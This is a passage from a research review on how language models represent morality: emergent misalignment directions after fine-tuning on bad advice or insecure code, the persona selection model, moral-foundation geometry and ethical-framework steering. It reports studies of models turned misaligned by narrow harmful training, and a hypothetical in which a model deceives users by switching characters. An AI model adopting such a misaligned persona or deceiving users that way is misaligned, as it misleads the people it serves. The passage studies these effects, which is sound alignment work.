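If one general structure underlies bad conduct, models trained on different bad examples should change in similar ways. Soligo and colleagues reported this similarity in 2025. The misalignment directions they computed as differences of means in separately trained models mostly had cosine similarities above 0.8 with each other.

Nadaf looked for the common structure before any harmful training. Nadaf gave the model the same answer twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Because the wording was identical, the difference in activations reflected the described speaker, whereas ordinary persona vectors also pick up differences in what the answers advise. The resulting four-dimensional subspaces for four domains, one of them code, overlapped by 0.51 on a scale where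 identical subspaces score 1 and random ones score 0.0008. About 82% of their common part lay outside a similar subspace for writing style.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on bad medical, financial and sports advice. In each copy, they ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a transformer layer that move information between tokens, by how far they moved the model along its misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. Transplanting those heads' outputs from one copy to another restored 59 to 119% of their original effect on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The experiment used only nine prompts, and the answers used to find all three directions came from the medical model, which could make the copies look more alike than they are.

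In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that whether fine-tuning produces similar misalignment directions depends on the training data. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from medical and financial advice had an average cosine of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a cosine of −0.04. Format accounts for some of the gap. When Li and colleagues rewrote the medical advice as code in a Qwen model, keeping its content, the new direction had a cosine of only 0.46 with the original. Harmless examples can also produce a direction similar to one from harmful examples. Training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, gave a direction with a cosine of 0.80 with the medical one.

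The strongest evidence on both sides comes from experiments that remove a component and count the remaining misaligned answers. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports another such test on a model trained with bad medical advice. The studies used different questions and judges, so rates can be compared only within a row.

| Study | What the researchers removed | Before | After | Random control |
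|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nadaf | Persona subspace, throughout training | 27.7% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* | The model's own persona direction, after training | about 21% | about 10% | about 22% |
| Haseeb and Tahir, medical | Changes to five attention heads | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir, finance | Changes to five attention heads | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
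| Li and colleagues | The medical model's own direction | 4.5% | 1.3% | – |
| Li and colleagues | The insecure-code model's direction, from the medical model | 4.5% | 15.3% | – |

Nadaf's first result is less decisive than it looks, because the model also stopped learning the bad advice it was training on. The method may have blocked bad advice of every kind. Removing the subspace after training eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Adding the subspace to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, while a random vector of the same length had no such effect.

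These results support a common structure among models trained on bad advice. Soligo and colleagues, Haseeb and Tahir, and much of Nadaf's work used the same three advice datasets. Nadaf's prompting results show that a model can represent a reckless speaker similarly in medicine and in code, but Li and colleagues' results suggest that training on insecure code changes a model through a different mechanism.

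### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) explain why training a model on a narrow task can change its behavior more broadly. In their account, a model learns characters in pretraining, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training, the stage that turns the model into an assistant, selects one of these characters, the Assistant, and refines it. To predict what a training example will teach, they ask what sort of character would give that answer to that request.

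One can write the strictest version of this idea as Bayes' rule:

P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) · P(character)

A malicious assistant is more likely than a careful one to write insecure code that the user did not request, so training on such code shifts the model towards the malicious persona. If the user asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant would write it too, so training on it hardly shifts the model. This would explain why inoculation prompting works. In this technique, developers add an explicit request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, which prevents the behaviour from spreading. The same reasoning applies to cases with no moral content. A model trained to use archaic bird names may state that the United States has 38 states, as if it were speaking in the nineteenth century.

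Marks and colleagues draw much of their internal evidence from work on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features and persona vectors. Autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the assistant made from it, so the two models share many features. Features that are active when people in ordinary text are sycophantic or secretive also make the Assistant sycophantic or secretive when researchers add them to its activations. Prompts and fine-tuning that change the character shift activations along the same persona vectors, and the Assistant Axis already exists in base models. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be biased, because features inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than features learned later.

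They leave open how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains. On what they call the operating system view, the model is a neutral simulator, and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, the model has alien goals of its own and only wears the Assistant as a mask. On the router view, which lies between these, post-training also builds a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a model can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to deny all knowledge of the 2024 Olympics by switching to Bob whenever someone mentions them. Neither character would be lying, but the system as a whole would deceive the user.

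A similar switch could change which moral framework a model's answers follow. The model might answer like a Kantian about promises and like a utilitarian about hospital budgets without containing any character who holds both views.

Some observations don't fit the simplest version of this account. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin toss would decide between a task the model liked and a harmful one it disliked. The model gave the outcome leading to the liked task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1%. Its base model had no such preference. The Assistant's preferences may have influenced text by another speaker, or the model may have acquired preferences of its own. Researchers have also found features that exist only after post-training, though in one study these made up less than 1% of all features.

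### Rival accounts and objections

Li and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on harmful data gave more evil answers to prompts that were closer to the training prompts in the original model's activations. They reject the idea that such fine-tuning installs a general evil persona. They measured this distance for 822 test prompts in 12 combinations of model and dataset, and found an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evil. When they told four models to be evil instead of fine-tuning them, the average correlation was near zero and its sign varied between models. Prompting and fine-tuning therefore seem to produce different kinds of misconduct.

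The correlation is less impressive than it looks because Li and colleagues averaged the prompts in groups of up to 20 and reported only the result from the best layer. In three of the four datasets, the nearby prompts were also more open-ended, which left more room for an evil answer. A learned character also need not appear equally in every context. Still, the result counts against the view that the model has simply become a different character.

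*Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether the new character is coherent. The researchers fine-tuned a Qwen model on six harmful datasets and asked each version whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI. The versions trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned description in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code, bad security advice or bad legal advice chose the aligned description every time, although they still gave many harmful answers. Code format alone can't explain this split, because the legal dataset contains advice rather than code. A preliminary analysis found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behaviour and for the model's assessment of itself. A model's behaviour and its description of its own character can therefore change separately,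 whereas one would expect some connection between the two in a human villain.

A third objection is that fine-tuning may damage a model's ability to play characters, including the moral voices that researchers want to measure. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as 100 different people, ten times per question. The original GPT-4o chose the lowest or highest rating in 19% of its answers, compared with 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four model families, the stability of repeated answers fell by 60% after training on secure code and by 75% after training on insecure code, so ordinary fine-tuning accounts for much of the instability. In Qwen3-235B, activations for 1,000 persona prompts also varied along fewer effective directions after insecure training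 than after secure training. Harmful training may therefore select a worse character and also blur the differences between the others.

Nadaf considers the more mundane possibility that training changes weights useful for the narrow task, and that some of those weights also affect other behaviour. If so, spreading a fixed amount of bad data over more domains should weaken the effect, whereas variety should strengthen it if the data is evidence about a character. In the test, training on four domains produced 26.9% misaligned answers, compared with an average of 15.4% for single domains. However, the difference was not statistically reliable, and two measures based on the model's probabilities pointed in opposite directions.

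### Adding and subtracting values in the weights

*Geometry of Values* (2026) studies conflicts between good values, whereas work on emergent misalignment contrasts good conduct with bad. Its 12,000 dilemmas are between honesty and justice, justice and autonomy, or autonomy and honesty. After fine-tuning, Llama-3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters followed a given preference with over 98% accuracy. The researchers then computed task vectors, which are the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, τ = θ(after) − θ(before). Task vectors therefore belong to a different space from the activation directions discussed so far.

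Part of such a vector only makes the model follow the format of the task. The researchers estimated that part from general instruction-following training and removed it. Subtracting a scaled version of the remainder from the weights reversed the preference, so a model that had ranked honesty above justice now ranked justice higher. Adding the vector for "honesty over justice" to the one for "justice over autonomy" should have produced a model that preferred honesty to autonomy, but it often didn't.

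The geometry suggests why. If each value had its own vector u, then

τ(honesty over justice) + τ(justice over autonomy) = (u_h − u_j) + (u_j − u_a) = u_h − u_a

and the sum would be exactly the preference for honesty over autonomy. If all three preference vectors have length 1, squaring both sides gives 2 + 2c = 1, so the first two must have a cosine c of −0.5. The vectors in *Geometry of Values* were nearly at right angles. Fine-tuning seems to have taught the models three unrelated choices, with no common ranking behind them.

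The values do not seem neatly separated, despite the low cosines, because separate vectors for honesty, justice and autonomy would have composed. The successful reversal is modest evidence, since with only two options a model can reverse its preference by flipping one decision. The failed addition does not prove that the original model lacks a ranking, because summed weight changes can interfere with each other. When Nadaf added the weight changes from four bad-advice models without further training, the combination had less effect than three of the four had individually.

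Other work on values finds more overlap. *Disentangling Consensus and Value-Specific Representations for Controllable Pluralistic Value Alignment of LLMs* reports that models trained separately on different values develop very similar representations when the training data contains several correlated values, so adjusting one value can shift the others. The *may research note* on mapping the values of language models reports that cosine similarities between persona vectors for different values correlate at about 0.32 with how training on one value affects support for another.

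### From good and bad characters to Kant and Mill

The experiments give fairly good evidence that a model's conduct is governed by something broader than a set of separate rules, including character-like features. They give almost no evidence about ethical theories. A Kantian and a utilitarian would both refuse to give reckless medical advice or hide a flaw in someone's code. Since these examples are about equally unlikely to come from either, Bayes' rule implies that training on them would leave the relative weights of the two unchanged. A model could have a single representation of decent people that doesn't distinguish Kantians from utilitarians and still show everything that Betley, Wang and their colleagues found.

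A better test would train a model on cases from a single domain where the theories disagree. The examples might all involve a person who keeps a promise even though breaking it would do more good. Researchers could then ask the model whether to lie to a murderer about where his intended victim is hiding, or whether to punish an innocent person to prevent a riot. They would train a control model on examples in which people keep the same promises for another reason, such as fear of being caught. If only the first model gave rule-based answers in the new domains, its training would have affected something like a Kantian outlook.

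Even that result would not show that the model stores the Kantian outlook separately from the utilitarian one. The effects of training could spread in the same way under the shared subspace hypothesis, and *How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports such a subspace in 13 models.

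## The geometry of moral foundations

Testing whether a model represents different moral concerns separately requires text that people have already sorted by concern. Moral psychology has plenty of vignettes, labelled social media posts and questionnaires, many of them based on Moral Foundations Theory. Researchers can use this text to compute a direction for each kind of concern and measure the angles between the directions. Two projects did this in 2026 and found that the directions differ but overlap. A third reported that models hardly separate virtue from vice at all, and much of the disagreement comes from how the three projects measured separation.

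### Moral Foundations Theory and the harm account

Moral Foundations Theory ties each moral concern to a different problem in human evolution. Care is about suffering and kindness, fairness about cheating and rights, loyalty about betraying one's group, authority about respect for legitimate leaders and traditions, and sanctity about purity and disgust. Liberty, a later addition, is about oppression. The theory predicts that care, fairness and liberty cluster as the individualising foundations because they protect persons, and that loyalty, authority and sanctity cluster as the binding foundations because they hold groups together. Conservatives tend to give the binding foundations more weight.

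The division of the foundations into two groups is less well established than the list of foundations itself. Atari and colleagues found in 2023 that the relations between foundations vary a good deal between societies, with no universal pattern. If a model doesn't show the two groups, the reason may therefore be a flaw in the theory rather than in the model.

Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend a simpler view, the theory of dyadic morality, which holds that nearly all moral judgement is based on perceived harm by one person to another. On this view, someone who condemns flag burning believes, perhaps without saying so, that somebody suffers from it.

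Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* that separate directions for the foundations in a model's activations support pluralism, while the harm account predicts a single axis. That inference is weak, because the harm account explains why people condemn things and doesn't imply that they confuse the things they condemn. A person who objects to treason and grave robbing for the same reason can still tell them apart. A sharper test would be to remove the direction for harm and check whether the model still condemns grave robbing.

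### Directions from vignettes

Yu's team started from the Moral Foundations Vignettes, one-sentence descriptions of someone behaving badly, such as a teenager who chuckles at an amputee on the subway. They had gpt-5-mini expand the set to about 200 vignettes per foundation, and added a control category about people who merely break social conventions. For each foundation, they averaged the activations at the last token of its vignettes and subtracted the average for the control vignettes. They did this in seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions, ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

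The control is good because both categories describe objectionable behaviour in the same format. The check on the machine-written vignettes is less convincing. Thirty-nine people rated them about as morally wrong as the originals (3.31 against 3.45 on a five-point scale), but these ratings don't show whether each vignette concerns the intended foundation, though experts did review the labels.

Yu and colleagues then tested the vectors on Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled, keeping only posts with a single, confident label. They scored each post by taking the dot product of its activation with the foundation's vector. They compared the scores of posts about each foundation, such as authority, with those of the non-moral baseline using a standardised Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other, in units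 of the spread within groups. In the seven base models, it ranged from 0.16 to 0.71.

Those numbers mean that, in the typical base model, a random authority post scores higher on the authority vector than a random baseline post 61% of the time, where chance is 50%. For loyalty, the weakest foundation, the figure is 56%. These results come from the best layer for each model and foundation, chosen from the layers where the difference had the expected sign. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the sign was wrong in a third of the layers.

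Vectors computed from one-sentence vignettes carry over to real posts in every base model, which is good evidence that models learn something about the foundations from pretraining alone. But the vectors beat chance by only six to eleven points, so the paper's phrase "highly separable" is too strong.

Instruction tuning changed this geometry differently across model families. It raised the separation for care in Llama-3.1-8B by 0.35 and for sanctity in Mistral-7B by 0.25, but lowered it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B. It also made the directions more consistent in both Llama models, cutting the share of layers with the wrong sign from 33% to 4% in the smaller model and from 25% to 3% in the larger. Measurements on OLMo-3 are also consistent with tuning adjusting an existing geometry. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) reports that the first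 stage of tuning rotated that model's general moral directions by about 40 degrees and that later stages left them there.

### Features that share a topic

For four of the models, Yu and colleagues found the ten sparse autoencoder features closest in direction to each foundation vector at each sampled layer. They used GPT-5.1 to describe the web texts that activate each feature most. Five people who knew moral foundations theory checked the descriptions and corrected about 8% of them.

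Some features seem to match their moral foundation. One care feature in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is most active on accounts of extreme suffering, such as maggots eating rabbits alive, and another on massacres and concentration camps. Many other features share only a subject with their foundation. The authority features include one for polite expert advice, such as tips on clearing clutter, one for company organisation charts and one for the word "assistant" in titles like "assistant professor". A fairness feature responds to the grading of medical evidence. The paper's text describes feature 90260 in layer 19 as a care feature for emotional distress, but its table lists it under authority, as a feature for organisational management. The search found no loyalty feature that GPT-5.1 could label with confidence.

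If these are the nearest features to the foundation vectors, the vectors probably contain a good deal of information about topic as well as moral concern. That would also explain the modest scores on Reddit, where people discuss authority without mentioning related topics such as organisation charts.

### Steering and spill-over

Yu and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the activations while the models answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which asks people to rate statements from 1 to 5. They computed the expected rating from each model's probabilities for the five answers. The largest vector they added was a fifth of the activation's usual length, and it lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by at most 2.25 points.

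In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, ratings rose almost linearly with the strength of the vector. Instruction tuning raised the slope from 0.41 to 1.42 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.13 to 2.62 in Mistral-7B, but lowered it in the Qwen models. At the greatest vector strength, a slope of 2.62 corresponds to a change of about half a point in the rating, and a slope of 0.13 to a change of less than 0.03.

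The count of 68 is weaker evidence than it seems, because for each combination the team searched all the layers and kept the one with the steepest slope in the intended direction. A combination failed only if no layer qualified. The team also didn't test random vectors of the same length for comparison. Steering with the ten nearest SAE features worked at least as well as the full vector in 17 of 20 cases, but some of those features concern management and expert advice, so a larger effect doesn't mean a purer moral concept. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, feature steering also lowered general knowledge scores more, by 3.4 points compared with 0.6 for the full vector.

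A vector is specific to one moral foundation only if steering with it leaves the others mostly unchanged, and there is little evidence that these vectors meet that standard. Yu and colleagues scored each vector on its own foundation's questions, so a vector that makes the model agree more with every statement would have passed. Their transfer test gives limited evidence of specificity. They steered with the difference between the care and authority vectors, which should make a model express more concern for others' welfare and less for tradition and conformity on a separate values questionnaire. The shift was in the predicted direction in 76% of cases. Answers to a question about political views should have moved towards the liberal end, but did so in only 4 of 14 models. Several tuned models' answers didn't move at all, perhaps because their training teaches them not to take political sides.

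Reblitz-Richardson measured spill-over more directly in OLMo-2 7B, though only as a preliminary check. Adding a foundation's direction affected that foundation's text more than the others' text, by 0.08 at strength 1 and by 3.59 at strength 20. Removing a direction also damaged its own foundation more than the rest. This experiment had no random control either, and the largest effects came at strengths that push activations outside their normal range. The published figures average over all six foundations, so they don't show whether removing the care direction has a different effect from removing the others, as the harm account would predict.

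### Collapse, isolation and integration in OLMo

The six foundation directions in OLMo-2 1B have an average cosine of 0.26, so their angles alone cause some spill-over: moving an activation one unit along one direction moves it, on average, 0.26 units along another. Reblitz-Richardson calls this pattern, which lies between collapse and isolation, integration. The directions are 38% shared, compared with 17% for six unrelated vectors.

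The paper's comparisons for judging that figure are unusually good. The non-moral control consists of six concepts (sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), with a matched neutral sentence for each example. In one variant, all six share a single set of 40 neutral sentences.

| Six directions | Mean cosine | Shared part |
|---|---|---|
| Non-moral concepts, each sentence with its own neutral match | 0.013 | 18% |
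| Moral foundations, probe weights | 0.26 | 38% |
| Moral foundations, difference of means | 0.41 | 51% |
| Non-moral concepts, one shared set of neutral sentences | 0.53 | 61% |

In the bottom row, six unrelated concepts look more unified than the moral foundations do because the same neutral text was subtracted from all of them. Yu's five vectors all subtract the same convention vignettes, so they probably share a component for the same reason, which makes a spill-over test more desirable. The choice of method matters too. A probe is fitted to whatever best separates the sentences, while a difference of means keeps everything that differs, including what all the moral sentences share. The 0.41 comes from the first layer, where probe weights gave 0.22.

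The moral cosine is about twenty times larger than that of its proper control, so the moral sentences share something that the control concepts don't. That may be emotion rather than morality, since sentences about cruelty and betrayal involve both. Only one of the six control concepts, sentiment, is related to emotion, and one concept can't create a direction common to all six. Reblitz-Richardson identifies the missing control, a set of emotionally charged but non-moral sentences with neutral matches, but didn't run it. That control matters because, in the earlier comparison of moral category and stance directions, the stance direction also raised evaluations of things with no moral content.

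The common part appears early in training. Before training, the mean cosine is 0.06 and the probes perform at chance. The mean cosine rises to 0.18 after 1,000 steps and peaks at 0.34 after 5,000, when probe accuracy is 97%. It then declines slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000, while accuracy barely changes. This suggests that the model first learns what moral text has in common and then gradually separates the kinds. However, part of the early rise may come from the measurement, because probes trained on a half-formed network give noisy directions, and noise pulls cosines towards zero. All cosines are also positive, with none near 1, in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and in one that routes each token through a few of 64 specialised subnetworks.

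These results come from 32 training pairs per foundation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the sentences from hand-written examples, so the directions may partly reflect how that model writes about each foundation. Reblitz-Richardson therefore computed new directions in the 7-billion-parameter model from 30 of the original human-written vignettes, five per foundation. The new directions were also all positively related to one another. But across the two datasets, directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 (authority) to 0.21 (liberty), lower than the mean cosines between different foundations within each dataset, which were about 0.4 or more by the same method.

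The care direction from one dataset resembles that dataset's loyalty direction more than it resembles the care direction from the other dataset. This is partly because an average over five vignettes is very noisy. Cosines of 0.2 are far above chance in 4,096 dimensions, but the agreement could come entirely from a component that all moral directions share. Showing that the care direction is specific to care would require comparing care in one dataset with loyalty in the other and finding a lower cosine than between the two care directions.

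### The predicted split

Neither project found the individualising and binding groups. The cosines in the middle of OLMo-2 1B, at layer 7, show why.

| | Fairness | Liberty | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Fairness | | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Liberty | | | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Loyalty | | | | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Authority | | | | | 0.30 |

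The direction for liberty is closest to those for authority and loyalty, although we would expect it to be near care and fairness. This makes sense if the directions reflect subject matter, since texts about oppression often discuss governments and rulers.

To test the grouping, Reblitz-Richardson compared the average cosine within the two predicted groups to the average between them, then repeated the calculation for every other way of dividing the six foundations into two sets of three. There are only ten such divisions, so even if the predicted one had ranked first, the p-value would have been 0.10, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The predicted division never ranked higher than fourth at any layer, which makes a strong grouping unlikely but does not rule out a weak one.

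Yu's team measured how well each pair of foundations could be separated on Reddit posts. Loyalty and authority were nearly indistinguishable in all 14 models, with distances from 0.06 to 0.27. Sanctity was clearly separated from every other foundation in 12 of the 14, and fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the distance between sanctity and authority was 0.82, and between loyalty and authority 0.07. At least for loyalty and authority, a direction that separates the vignettes hardly separates the posts. These results, reported in an appendix, are hard to reconcile with the paper's main claim of five separable, "irreducible" dimensions.

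The two papers agree more than their summaries suggest. In OLMo too, loyalty and authority are the closest pair, fairness is closer to authority than to care, and care and sanctity have the lowest average cosines with the rest. Reblitz-Richardson highlights that a clustering algorithm paired care with sanctity at 10 of 16 layers, and suggests that both concern protection. But in all three layers for which the paper gives full figures, the cosine between care and sanctity is below the average for all pairs. The algorithm may pair them because they are left over after it has joined the other foundations.

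Two teams using different models, texts and measures found loyalty, authority and fairness in the middle, with care and sanctity at opposite edges. Yu and colleagues suggest that tuning pulls the middle three closer together because it rewards compliance. Base models have the same arrangement, so most of it must come from ordinary text. Laws, leaders, rights and nations appear together in news and history, while suffering and purity are discussed elsewhere.

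### How dilemmas relate to their foundations

A moral choice often sets two foundations against each other. A nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours of agony, which sets care against authority. Reblitz-Richardson had Claude write 20 such scenarios for each of the 15 pairs of foundations, trained a probe for each pair to separate the dilemmas from matched neutral text, and asked how much of the resulting direction lies in the plane of its two foundation directions:

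S = ‖projection of the dilemma direction onto the plane of foundations A and B‖²

S would be 1 if a dilemma direction were only a mixture of its two foundations, and about 0.001 for a random vector in 2,048 dimensions. It averaged 0.091 over layers, compared with 0.039 in planes of two foundations that the dilemma doesn't involve, so the model does represent which foundations a dilemma involves. The dilemma's two foundations contributed about equally. At the best layer for each pair, S averaged 0.118, leaving 88% of the direction unexplained.

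The experiment can't show that the model represents the tension and not a verdict, as Reblitz-Richardson concludes. The probes learned to separate dilemmas from neutral text, which requires no verdict, and the texts mention both foundations, so one would expect equal contributions anyway. The unexplained 88% needn't be tension either. The single-foundation sentences are plain statements while the dilemmas are brief stories, and the paper's own analysis traces much of the gap between them to that difference in style.

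A value of 9 or 12% for a dilemma is not obviously low, because even the same foundation measured in two datasets had a cosine of at most 0.21, which means the two directions shared at most about 4% of their squared length. These directions are too imprecise to show whether a dilemma is more than the sum of its parts.

### When a subspace is too large to be moral

Measuring how much of a vector lies in a "moral subspace" becomes more misleading as the subspace grows, because even a random vector in d dimensions has, on average, k/d of its squared length inside any k-dimensional subspace. With two dimensions out of 2,048, that share is negligible. But a researcher who keeps adding dimensions until they capture most of the variation in moral text could easily end up with 400 out of 4,096, and a random vector's projection onto that subspace would be about 31% as long as the vector itself.

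A small subspace can fail the same way if the activations occupy few dimensions. In the refusal study, the moral subspace has three dimensions, one for each of three datasets of moral text. But at the token just before OLMo-3 begins its answer, activations vary along only about 14.7 effective dimensions, so chance alone would put about √(3/14.7), or 45%, of a vector's length inside the subspace. Directions already known to be moral scored 40 to 47%, while random directions with a realistic spread scored up to 56%. The measure therefore could not distinguish moral directions from random ones at that position. Reblitz-Richardson rejects such measurements wherever activations have fewer than 30 effective dimensions, and tests known moral directions alongside any new one.

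### The claim of moral indifference

Li, Teng and Wang (2026), however, conclude in *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* that current models have an inherent moral indifference, because their activations fail to separate even opposite moral categories. They tested 23 open models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters, including base models, tuned models and guard models trained to flag unsafe text.

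They used Social-Chemistry-101, a large collection of everyday actions with crowd-sourced judgements. For each action, they multiplied how good or bad an annotator found it by how widely the annotator thought others would agree, which gave a score from 0 to 1 for categories such as care, harm, fairness and cheating. They put 16,315 actions into a prompt of the form "[action] is morally", averaged the activations over all the tokens, and subtracted the average over all actions. Then they computed a prototype for each category from the actions with a score of 1, and took the cosine between the prototypes of opposites such as care and harm.

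In most models, the representations of moral opposites did not point in opposite directions. Their cosine similarity in the middle layers was often above 0.5, and it was much the same in base, tuned and guard versions. Only the gpt-oss-120b models had average similarities below zero, between −0.38 and −0.03. The activations also tracked the *degree* of virtue or vice poorly, with rank correlations below 0.55 even at the best layer.

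This result addresses a different question from the other two papers, although it seems to contradict them. Yu and Reblitz-Richardson compared foundations with each other and with neutral or conventional text, while Li and colleagues compared the good and bad ends of one foundation. Comforting a child and hitting a child are both about children and suffering, so a model that recognises the subject well will place them close together.

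A little algebra shows how much a cosine of 0.5 leaves open. Suppose the prototype for care is t + s and the one for harm is t − s, where t is what they have in common and s, at right angles to it, is the difference between good and bad. Then

cos = (‖t‖² − ‖s‖²) / (‖t‖² + ‖s‖²)

and a cosine of 0.5 means that s is 58% as long as t. That is a large difference, and a probe could read it easily if individual actions didn't scatter too widely around their prototypes. Subtracting the average over all actions doesn't help, because it leaves in place whatever is specific to care and harm as a topic.

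Averaging over all the tokens probably adds to the effect, since most words in a sentence convey its topic and only a few show whether the act was good. Yu's team instead used the last token, whose representation can draw on the whole sentence. But averaging can't be the main explanation, because Reblitz-Richardson also averaged over tokens and the probes still separated moral from neutral sentences almost perfectly.

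Li and colleagues did train probes, to predict all ten scores at once, and report that the best model explained only 26% of the variation. Part of that low figure comes from their formula. They use adjusted R², which lowers the score according to the number of inputs:

adjusted R² = 1 − (1 − R²)(n − 1) / (n − d − 1)

Here n is the number of test examples and d is the size of the activation. Statisticians use this correction when they score a model on the data it learned from. On separate test data, overfitting already lowers R², so the formula penalises it twice, and it penalises models with large activations most. With d = 4,096 and n = 8,193, an R² of 0.50 would become zero. The paper reports values as low as −50,000 in the deep layers of gpt-oss-120b, which it takes as a sign that moral information disappears there. The same penalty may partly explain the finding that larger models do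 no better. The labels also limit the score, because the team kept only actions with a single annotator, and one person's sense of how bad something is will never be fully predictable.

The papers agree that when an algorithm groups the activations without labels, the groups barely match the five foundations. Li and colleagues found a score below 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance, and Reblitz-Richardson got 0.03 in a similar test on OLMo-2 7B. Although a probe can find the foundations, they aren't the main difference between moral sentences.

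Li and colleagues also tried to repair the problem by training a sparse autoencoder on Qwen3-8B, adjusting its few moral features to fit the human scores, and adding its output to the model's activations. They tested the altered model on Flames, a Chinese set of harmful and tricky requests. With Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge, it beat the original in up to 75.4% of comparisons, and the number of perfect answers out of 1,000 rose from 908 to 953. They take this as proof that moral indifference causes bad behaviour. But the altered model won more than 60% of comparisons whichever layer they changed, which suggests that the improvement came from something less specific than a repaired moral structure. Repeating the test with the unadjusted autoencoder would show how much the moral adjustment contributed.

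These measurements found that models represent what is at stake in a situation more prominently than whether somebody acted well, so "indifference" is the wrong word for the result. One could separate the two by collecting descriptions of good and bad acts for every foundation, all in the same style, computing a good-versus-bad direction within each foundation, and testing it on the others. If the direction for kind versus cruel also separated loyal acts from treacherous ones, the different topics would share a moral scale. Repeating the test with the model answering as a Kantian and as a utilitarian would show whether a change of persona alters the scale or only the position of particular acts on it.

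## Steering between rule-based and consequence-based reasoning

Moral foundations describe what is at stake in a situation, and ethical theories determine how to reach a verdict about it. Two studies from 2026 look for differences between ethical theories inside models and try to control them. One finds a direction that separates questions about rules from questions about outcomes. The other blocks the pathway for one ethical framework so that the model favours its rival. Together, they are the strongest evidence so far that researchers can adjust a model's moral framework separately from its other behaviour.

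### Crossing the framing with the verdict

If a model answers questions about rules differently from questions about outcomes, it may just be shifting between strict and lenient. To distinguish such a shift from a difference in reasoning, *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) builds a two-by-two dataset. Each question cites either a rule or the effects on the people involved, and its correct answer either permits or prohibits the act. The training set has 180 questions for each of the four combinations. The scenarios and correct answers come from ETHICS, Moral Stories and Social Chemistry 101.

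Shi also wrote 32 new questions by hand, including ten pairs in which the two framings have opposite correct answers. In one pair, a doctor has a single dose of a rare medicine. A ten-year-old needs it, and so does a 70-year-old who was on the waiting list first. The question in both versions is whether it is acceptable to treat the 70-year-old. In the rule version, the doctor must follow a first-come-first-served rule, so the correct answer is "acceptable". In the consequence version, treating the child would save about 60 more life-years, so the correct answer is "unacceptable".

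Each version mentions only the consideration that supports its own answer, so a model could get both right by accepting the premise it has just read. Kant and Mill would each have to decide whether the queue or the life-years matter more.

Shi tested instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and recorded the activation at the last token of each question. At each layer, Shi trained one logistic regression probe to predict the framing and another to predict the correct verdict. An activation's score on a probe is its dot product with the direction of the probe's weights. The table shows how the two scores correlate with the framing, the correct verdict and each other at each model's best layer.

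| Model | Framing score and framing | Framing score and verdict | Verdict score and verdict | Framing score and verdict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.899 | 0.025 | 0.856 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.875 | 0.002 | 0.888 | −0.032 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.978 | 0.007 | 0.909 | −0.021 |

Shi rightly concludes that the models do not place framing and verdict on a single scale of strictness, since one score cannot track two unrelated labels. The near-zero correlations in the last column add little evidence for this. The four combinations of framing and verdict are equally common in the data, so the two labels are unrelated, and any two scores that each follow one of them will be nearly unrelated too. Shi also calls the two directions orthogonal, but that depends on the cosine between the directions, not the correlation between the scores, and either can be near zero when the other isn't.

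The result also does not rule out the single moral axis hypothesis, which predicts something close to one verdict direction shared by both framings and a separate framing direction. Training the verdict probe only on rule questions and testing it on consequence questions would be more informative. If the model uses separate moral structures for the two, the probe should fail to transfer.

It is also unclear what the verdict direction tracks. The probe predicted the correct answer to all 240 benchmark test questions, while Qwen answered only 61% correctly. Either the model has information it doesn't use, or the permitted and prohibited items differ in some superficial way that reveals the answer.

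### Steering along the framing direction

Shi measured the effect of steering as the logarithm of the total probability of answers such as "acceptable" and "yes", minus the logarithm of the total for answers such as "unacceptable" and "no". A shift of +1 therefore multiplies the odds of a favourable answer by about 2.7. Shi added the framing direction to Qwen's activations at layer 10 with a strength of 60, about 14% of an activation's usual length.

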